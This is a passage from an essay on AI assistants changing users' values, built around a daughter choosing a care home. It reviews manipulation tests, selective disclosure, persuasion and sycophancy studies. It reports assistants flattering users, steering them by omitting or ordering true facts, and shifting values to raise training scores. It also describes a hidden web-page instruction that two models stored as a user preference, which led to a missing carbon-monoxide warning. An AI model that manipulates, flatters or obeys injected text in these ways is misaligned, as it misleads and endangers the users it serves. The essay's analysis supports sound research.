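Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation interferes with people's ability to respond to the reasons they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that there are many notions of a reason (moral, prudential, subjective, objective) and that the account is hard to evaluate until someone picks one. For questions of value, this brings back the original problem, because we can't say whether the assistant helped the daughter respond to her reasons without knowing how strong a reason she has to take her father in.

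**Would the person have consented beforehand?** The altruist would refuse to read the novel if she knew what it would do to her, so this test rules the novel out, whatever she would say afterwards. The test can also explain why some manipulation seems excusable. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. If Tonya had asked for this help in advance, the friend would be carrying out Tonya's own decision, though it would still be better to help her without manipulation.

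The drawback of this test is that it protects whatever values a person already has. A man raised to despise his neighbours would never have agreed to a summer of dinners that would leave him fond of them. Yet most people would say the dinners improved him, and by the end he would say so too.

Using several tests together helps because each can catch cases that another misses. Gorin's patient liar passes the reasoning test but fails the disclosure test, and the bliss machine passes the disclosure test but fails the prior consent test. Combining tests doesn't help with cases like the dinners, where the man objects at first and later approves. Any rule for those cases has to favor either his earlier or his later judgment, and asking him won't settle which, because his answer depends on when he is asked.

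### Ammann on legitimate value change

Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, tries to avoid taking sides in this way. Ammann starts from the premise that people's values are malleable and that AI systems increasingly affect how those values change. Designers can then make the mistake of building systems that cause illegitimate changes or that prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept all its users' values as it found them would make the second mistake. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution makes decisions rather than whether the decisions are good.

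*The Value Change Problem*, Ammann's essay series, compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep during parts of a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos, and is obsessed a few weeks later.

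All three end up with the same harmless value, so if Elsa's case is worse than Daniel's, the difference must lie in the process. Ammann proposes that the difference depends on how much people directed the change themselves and how able they were to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult made this very hard for Elsa. Ammann places Finley between them and presents the proposal as a starting point.

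Ammann accepts that the criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. The criterion seems better suited to coercion than to pleasant conversation. The daughter could have closed the app whenever she liked, so she looks much more like Daniel than Elsa. But people change course when they notice that something is wrong. She had no reason to think anything was, and if the assistant steered her, it did so partly by leaving her satisfied.

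*Risks from causing illegitimate value change* explains how an AI could illegitimately change a user's values without anybody intending it. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, and simple wants are easier to guess. An assistant rewarded for good guesses might therefore gradually turn someone who enjoys trying new dishes into someone who always orders a burger and fries.

In a reply to the essay, a researcher who works on recommendation systems objects that such systems don't always gain from making people predictable, since clickbait can win a click now and leave the person harder to predict later. The researcher thinks the main problem is that nobody knows how to specify which value changes are legitimate, so even a benevolent company would give its assistant a slightly wrong objective. If the company trained the assistant to do well over many conversations, the assistant could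 learn to change its users in whatever ways raised its score. This is a strong point, and it means removing the profit motive wouldn't be enough, although people dispute how far good intentions in an AI adviser would help.

### Using deliberative polls as a yardstick

Another approach is to skip the definition and compare AI with a process that most people already consider legitimate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again.

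Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. About half the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered climate, voting, taxes and benefits. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the others talked to it about travel. The researchers gave the models almost no instructions because they wanted to measure their default influence on people.

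The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the general political questions and 1.30 for the chatbot questions. Some of this movement is noise, since people rarely give the same answer to a question twice.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This is a small reason not to use people's ratings of a conversation to judge how it affected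 their views.

The deliberative polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it about the same. The spread of opinion also narrowed in the polls but widened slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may agree with users more than a stranger from the other party would, but they didn't test this.

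Whether any of this is reassuring depends on the standard used to judge it. In their essay about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt ask readers to assume that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and discussion. That is plausible, and participants in such polls do measurably learn things. But experts choose which facts participants get in the briefing materials, and a different random sample might have changed its opinions differently.

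A bigger limitation is that the benchmark compares people's final views. Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural, and deliberative polling is a procedure, but the experiment doesn't measure how the AI changed anyone's mind. An assistant that used faulty arguments to push everybody towards the poll's result would score very well. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers shouldn't train models to match the polls.

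Averages can also hide opposite shifts. Suppose a poll raised average support for a policy by half a point. An assistant that moved half its users up by two points and the other half down by one would produce the same average change. The association did hold within political parties and among people with similar starting views, which makes this less of a worry.

The six models had no part in the polls, which is one requirement for an anchor, but this may not be true of future polls. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they say the benchmark needs a steady supply of new polls. Citizens will probably use AI assistants to prepare for those polls, as will the experts who write the briefing materials. Agreement between a model and a poll could then mean that AI had influenced the poll.

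For now, the benchmark seems most useful as an alarm. If a new model regularly moved people in the opposite direction to the polls, that would be a good reason to investigate. Agreement with the polls is weaker evidence. Private decisions, such as what this woman owes her father, have no poll to compare with because no random sample of citizens has met to discuss them.

### What moral truth would add

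Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, so they can object that this discussion assumed from the start that values have no outside check. On their view, the altruist who read the novel either learned something about ethics or made a mistake, just as Bob's listener made a mistake about arithmetic. This also gives them an easy answer to Enoch's question about why anyone should correct desires.

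Realism would also justify some methods that are otherwise hard to defend. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that people should reason about values using methods that work in science and mathematics, where they can check the results. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, for example, simplicity should count in ethics too. He asks why that would follow if there is nothing in ethics to be accurate about. A realist can answer that there is, but would still have to show that simplicity is a sign of moral truth. Realism would also make agreement better evidence. If people who had talked to very different assistants all reached the same view, a realist could take this as a sign that they had discovered a moral truth, provided the assistants hadn't learned the view from the same source.

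But people can use a truth to check an influence only if they can find out that truth independently of the influence. Bob's listener can check by counting pebbles. For moral questions, people mostly rely on intuitions and arguments, which a persuasive AI would change. The new egoist will say that the novel helped her see the moral truth, and even if realism is true, her former self has no additional way to show that she is wrong.

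Realists can reply that some moral truths are more certain than any argument against them. If an assistant led its users to approve of cruelty for fun, everyone would know that something had gone wrong. This check is useful, but Carlsmith can use nearly the same one without realism, since he already counts torturing cats as a mistake for him. The check also works only for easy questions. An assistant could answer every question about cruelty correctly and still nudge thousands of families towards care homes. If there is a fact about what the daughter owes her father, she has to find it using the same conversations that may have misled her.

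## Steering a person with true arguments, selectively presented

An assistant could mislead the daughter in those conversations through selective presentation, which means telling a person only true things, chosen to support one conclusion. She could check every statement, find it accurate, think it over carefully and still reach the conclusion the assistant wanted.

### Twelve considerations

Suppose she wants to know whether her father would settle at the care home within a year. This is a question of fact, so she can give the answer a probability, and she starts at 50%. Twelve independent considerations bear on it. Six of them double the odds that he would settle (for example, he likes company, and two of his old neighbours live there). The other six halve the odds (for example, he hated both his stays in hospital, and he sleeps badly in strange rooms).

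If she hears all twelve arguments, the six doublings and six halvings of her odds cancel and she stays at 50%. If the assistant mentions only the six favourable ones, and she takes them as a fair sample of what there is to know, her odds double six times, from 1 to 1 up to 64 to 1, which is a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. She has weighed all six correctly, but she is mistaken about how the assistant chose them.

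Once she knows about the selection, her conclusion should depend on the assistant's rule for selecting. If it mentions every favourable consideration and no others, and she knows there are twelve in total, then the six it left out must be unfavourable. She can count them against the home without hearing them, which brings her back to 50%.

Suppose instead that the assistant stops after six favourable considerations, even if there are more. She then learns only that at least six of the twelve were favourable. Let each consideration be favourable with probability 2/3 if he would settle and 1/3 if he wouldn't, which produces the doubling and halving above. At least six of the twelve would be favourable about 93% of the time if he would settle, and 18% of the time if he wouldn't. Her odds should rise to a little over 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

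If the assistant has thirty considerations to choose from, it can find six favourable ones about 96% of the time even when he wouldn't settle. Hearing six true and relevant points should therefore raise her estimate that he would settle only from 50% to about 51%. This is a particular problem with AI systems because they know so much. If a neighbour who knows far less can think of six good things about the home, that is probably useful evidence that he would settle.

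She might notice the slant, since six considerations drawn at random from twelve, half of them favourable, would all be favourable only once in 924 draws. But the assistant can make the answer look balanced by swapping one favourable point for a drawback. Five points in favour and one against still take her to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

### When silence gives the bad news away

Economists have studied a single informant with a stake in the listener's choice, and one of their results is reassuring. They call it unravelling, and *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces it to a 1981 article by the economist Paul Milgrom. Suppose every care home has an inspection score from 1 to 5, which it can publish or keep quiet about but can't fake:

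1. A home with a 5 publishes, so that families don't confuse it with worse homes.
2. Families then know that a silent home has a 4 at most.
3. A home with a 4 is now the best of the silent ones, so it publishes too.
4. The same reasoning applies to homes with a 3 and then a 2, until families can safely read silence as a 1.

Leaving things out then achieves nothing. The daughter reasoned this way when she counted the six missing considerations against the home. But the result holds only if publishing is free, the scores can be checked, and families know that every home has a score and wants to look good.

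Families also have to reason about what they weren't told. According to *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, the uninformed side has to interpret an omission "in the most pessimistic way". Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model comes out cheaper over its lifetime. A wary buyer would wonder which other charts the salesman could have brought. It is harder to stay that wary through two weeks of friendly conversation.

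### The prosecutor and the judge

A speaker can sometimes steer even a listener who understands exactly what the speaker is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

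Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that half the defendants with incriminating results are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in every 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

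Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this because it only constrains her beliefs on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. She also gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation she is still right in 70, because she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones.

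An assistant has the same kind of power when it chooses what to look up. Suppose the daughter thinks there is a 30% chance that her father would settle, and would choose the home if she thought the chance was at least 50%. She would learn a great deal from a week's trial stay. An assistant that favoured the home might look up residents' satisfaction ratings instead of ever suggesting one. Those ratings could be good at every home where he would be happy and at many where he wouldn't. The assistant could then honestly report whatever it found.

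Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that if the listener updates correctly, no other way of communicating gets the informant a better result, so the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 60% of cases. This limit does not apply when the listener trusts the informant. If the daughter starts out 30% confident and takes six favourable points at face value, she ends up about 96% confident, and an assistant with thirty considerations to choose from can nearly always find six that are favourable.

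### What users don't know about the assistant

The judge knows what the prosecutor wants, but the daughter doesn't know what outcome, if any, her assistant is steering her toward. The company that runs it may have given it instructions she can't see, and its training may have left it with a bias that nobody intended. If it doesn't mention falls, she can't tell whether it is leaving out good or bad news about the home. *Silence is Safest* concerns a similar uncertainty on the informant's side, where a firm that doesn't know what its audience would like to hear may prefer to disclose nothing.

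She doesn't know what information it has either. A home has its own inspection score, but an assistant that doesn't mention falls may have no figures, or may be keeping the answer short. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five AI models about 100 everyday decisions and varied only the assistant's stored notes about the user. With neutral notes, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical. Adding one line, that the user "prefers short, simple answers", raised this to between 12% and 64%, depending on the model. Of the incomplete answers, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything was missing.

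In another version, the user asked for a summary of a web page containing a hidden line that told AI assistants the user didn't want warnings. Two of the five models saved this every time as the user's own preference. One of them later told a user with an attached garage to run a generator "under an eave or awning", without mentioning carbon monoxide. The models were mostly small and cheap, and AI judges graded the answers, so the rates may not carry over to the best assistants. When an assistant leaves something out only to be brief, a user who takes the omission as a sign of bad news about one option will often be wrong.

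An AI model resembles the prosecutor more than a human adviser does in one respect, because training gives it habits of selection that it applies to everyone, much as the prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows the result. But a user can't infer those habits from one conversation, while the judge can see how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Both results also assume that the listener's goals stay fixed. The judge never starts to care less about convicting innocent people, but the daughter's conversations may change how much weight she gives to her marriage or to her father's loneliness.

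A warning can supply some of the missing knowledge. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to do this and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that participants were persuaded less when they knew the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

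Some of Orchinik and Rand's participants also learned which conclusion the AI would argue for, but this made no significant difference. If the unravelling argument is right, it should have helped a lot, because listeners need to know which side the AI is arguing for to interpret what it leaves out. Perhaps the side was obvious after a message or two, or perhaps people gave less weight to everything the AI told them without considering what it had omitted. Discounting everything would protect them from a slanted assistant, but it would also mean they learned less from a fair one.

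### How much one-sided information moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers drew the positions from a politically balanced set of 707 and told the models to argue for them. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

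Conversations changed people's opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than that. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it 3.6 points more. This may be partly because a conversation has room for more claims.

The number of claims mattered a good deal. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Some well-known techniques did worse than that, including appeals to the participant's own moral values and "deep canvassing", which means drawing out people's views before arguing. Giving the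 model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose with information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99), and the instructions also differed in other ways. Other comparisons support the same link. In one, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade best, and the system sent that one. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and they also made about one more claim per conversation, even though the second model chose replies only for persuasiveness. In later work, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) again found that the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion,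 and *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI discussing conspiracy theories changed beliefs about as much when it supplied facts without being told to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues also fact-checked 466,769 claims using an AI model with web search, whose ratings correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. With those combinations, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of the claims it made in those conversations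 were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Without their inaccurate claims, the most persuasive conversations would still contain about 16 claims each, nearly three times the total in an average conversation. A rule that assistants may state only truths would be worth having, but it would probably leave intact much of their power to steer people.

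The experiments don't show how much of the movement came from what the models left out, because the AI didn't present both sides in any condition. Some participants may have learned things that a fair account would also have taught them. But the models argued for whichever position the researchers assigned, so a shift towards a position isn't evidence that it had the better case. At 0.3 points per claim, real people are also much harder to move than the trusting listener, who doubles the odds with each claim and reaches 98%, although agreement ratings and probabilities aren't exactly comparable.

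### Order and wording

The models in those experiments had instructions to persuade. A more ordinary case is an assistant working for an organisation that wants the user to make a particular choice. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three true facts in favour of a decision and three against it. For each scenario, the models wrote a neutral summary and a summary on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as persuading people to take up a financial product.

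The models mentioned about 99% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts regardless of the goal, but the goal did affect the order. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often. The wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations. For example, describing an $8,900 maximum as "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound smaller. Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently more neutral. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, so they can evidently avoid it in some settings.

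This is only mildly reassuring about omission, because six short facts fit easily into a summary and the daughter's assistant has far more that it could leave out. It also means that a check for missing facts would have passed nearly all of these answers. That check ignores the order of the facts, which matters most for someone whose decision depends on whether she hears about the price or her childhood first.

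### Every adviser selects

Nobody can give advice without leaving things out, and an assistant that recited thirty considerations would be no use to someone tired late at night. Selection can also serve the listener. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners that use personal data to choose what to tell each person, and shows how both sides can benefit. So an assistant may select what to present, but it needs a standard for doing so fairly.

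Giving both sides equal time is a poor standard. If ten of the twelve considerations favoured the home and two counted against it, the full set would give odds of 256 to 1 in its favour. An assistant that presented two from each side would leave the daughter at even odds.

A better standard would require the selection to lead her to roughly the same conclusion as the full set of arguments would. In the original example, three points on each side would do that. This standard is reasonable for questions of fact, if somebody knows the full set. It is less useful for the question of what she owes her father, since she might reach different conclusions from the same full set depending on the order and vividness of the arguments.

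A more practical standard is that the assistant should tell her the same things whichever conclusion it favours. This is close to untainted reflection, and it can be tested without knowing the right answer. The paired summaries in *JANUS* suggest that a developer could give a model the same facts with opposite goals and compare what it writes. This test would miss a constant bias. If training had left a model biased towards care homes in general, it might favour them under every instruction, including the neutral one.

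The daughter could try a crude version herself. She could turn off the assistant's memory, open two new conversations, and say in one that she is leaning towards the care home and in the other towards taking her father in. If the two answers raise very different points, the assistant is choosing them partly to suit her stated preference. If the answers match, both may still be slanted towards the same option.

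She can't find an omission by rereading the answer, however carefully. AI checkers have similar trouble. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models grading clinical notes could confirm what a note contained but tended to miss what it lacked. They did much better when they had to give a verdict on each fact that should be there, but this required a list of those facts. Researchers have also given omission much less attention than false statements. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, searched the papers from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission".

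In Cahyono's more successful remedy, the model also starts with a list, writing down one to three things that this user must know before it sees the user's stored preferences. Only then does it write the short answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction never to leave out anything important. The instruction mostly made models admit that they had left something out, which at least lets the user know to ask.

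The safest list for the daughter is one that her assistant didn't write, such as a charity's set of questions to ask a care home. She can use it to see what the assistant never raised, which should work well for falls, fees and staffing. A second adviser who wanted the opposite outcome might also supply some of the missing points. A list of what a daughter might owe her father would be much harder to write, and its author would also have to decide what to leave out.

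## Assistants that agree, and reflection that confirms what a person already thought

An assistant can also select its points without favouring an outcome itself. It can bring up whatever supports the option the daughter says she is leaning towards, whether that is the care home or her spare room. This is a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The daughter ends up surer of the view she started with and believes she has tested it.

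### What an echo does to confidence

Suppose she is 60% sure that her father would settle at the home. She asks an adviser she thinks is right 80% of the time, and it agrees with her. It would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong, so her odds rise fourfold, from 1.5 to 1 up to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If she asks again the next day, gets the same answer and treats it as independent evidence, her odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%.

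But if the adviser simply echoes her, it would have agreed just as surely if she were wrong, so she should still be only 60% sure. Her brother, who is 60% sure that their father wouldn't settle, could have the same two conversations and come away 96% sure of it.

A real assistant probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose it echoes her half the time and gives its honest opinion the other half. It then agrees 90% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if she is wrong, so one agreement should raise her confidence only to about 69%. It disagrees only when it is giving its honest opinion, so its disagreement is as informative as a fully honest adviser's and should lower her confidence to 27%. Someone who knows that her assistant tends to agree should therefore give less weight to its agreement, but not to its objections.

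### How training on approval produces it

Companies train assistants partly on people's approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people even slightly favour replies that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree.

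*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of assistants agreeing with their users. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. The assistants also dropped correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

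The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, and more truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

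A preference model can still score a false reply above a true one in particular cases. Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the Claude 2 preference model. A persuasive reply endorsing the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These judges didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and someone who did might well do worse.

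Approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some before reinforcement learning began, and training the model to score well on the preference model increased some kinds but not others. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Giving way when the user objected was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. So a user who talks an assistant out of its answer learns very little about whether the answer was good.

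### How sycophantic current models are

The measured rate of sycophancy depends a good deal on the test. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and point out that the research doesn't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *SycEval*, a 2025 study of mathematical and medical questions, found sycophancy in 58% of interactions. Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that this widely cited figure includes cases where the user was right and the model was right to agree.

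Personal advice is closer to the daughter's situation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, even though forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong.

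Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports lower rates in roughly 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance.

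Later results are mixed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1.77 and Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 in Anthropic's own audits, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. But *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average score for Google's Gemini models worsened from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then returned to about where it started in version 3.0. Sycophancy also depends on what the model knows about the user. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could infer them accurately from the conversation, and after two weeks the daughter's assistant can infer quite a lot about her.

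### Can careful reasoning protect people?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain why some people come out of long chatbot conversations certain of outlandish things. One accountant came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. It is tempting to blame such people's reasoning, so the researchers built a model of a user who reasons perfectly from what the chatbot tells her:

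1. The user starts at 50% between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the view she voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
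4. She updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). It happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and half the time at π = 1, when the reports no longer depended on the truth.

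Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence made these spirals rarer but didn't end them, because it could still choose which true evidence to report. In the model, when the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A chatbot that picks the more agreeable of two true items does so 64% of the time, since it fails only when both items point to the truth. She takes each report as a fair sample, so each one that supports the false view multiplies her odds on it by 1.5. If the chatbot always selects this way, she will on average drift further towards the false view once she is more than about 71% sure of it.

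Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its behaviour. She spiralled much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the sycophancy was obvious enough for her to discount it. The chatbot that told only truths harmed this user more than the one that made things up, probably because it is harder to detect that a chatbot is leaving out facts than that it is inventing them.

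The simulated user hears from nobody but the chatbot, so the model can't predict how often real people will spiral. The researchers suggest a π of 50% to 70% for leading models, but they take this range from *SycEval*, which also counted justified agreement. The model does show that better reasoning is not a complete defence. Better reasoning would presumably protect people even less on a question such as what a daughter owes her father, where no steady supply of evidence pulls them back towards a right answer.

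### What happens to real people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans and first published two of them in a 2025 preprint. In two experiments, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives, and the chatbot either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

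People who got the affirming replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and 1.04 points for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In two of the experiments, the researchers tested whether a warm tone or a belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects, and neither did. The affirming replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain the effects.

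Participants rated the affirming chatbot's replies as better and trusted it more. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that people used such words equally often about both chatbots. If the affirming chatbot gave worse help, participants approved slightly more of the worse help. Such approval is useless or even misleading as evidence that an assistant has behaved well.

However, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of flattery. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

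Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included a control group that talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Hedrih (2026) describes the three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans either discussed gun control with GPT-4o or joined the control group. In the gun control discussions, the chatbot validated the person's view, challenged it or had no special instructions. The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third (1,183 people) added Claude and Gemini.

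According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28 points. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. These are small changes from short conversations. The third experiment tested validation and facts separately. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. An assistant that didn't flatter people could therefore still entrench their views by giving them one-sided facts.

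Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This is nearly the opposite of how people should judge them, based on the arithmetic of the echoing adviser.

Agreement can also stop people from finding out that they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gave 557 people the puzzle of working out the rule behind some numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and sees only examples like 8, 10, 12 will never discover that the rule is broader. People who talked to an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average. Those who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often as people with the sycophantic AI. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of beginners' mistaken beliefs than a more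 sycophantic one.

Recognizing flattery may do little to weaken its effect. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recounts a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. Participants whom the researchers had repeatedly told that the praise had nothing to do with how they played still rated their own performance higher than people who got generic feedback.

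### A large study that found the opposite

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, which brought those with opposing leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

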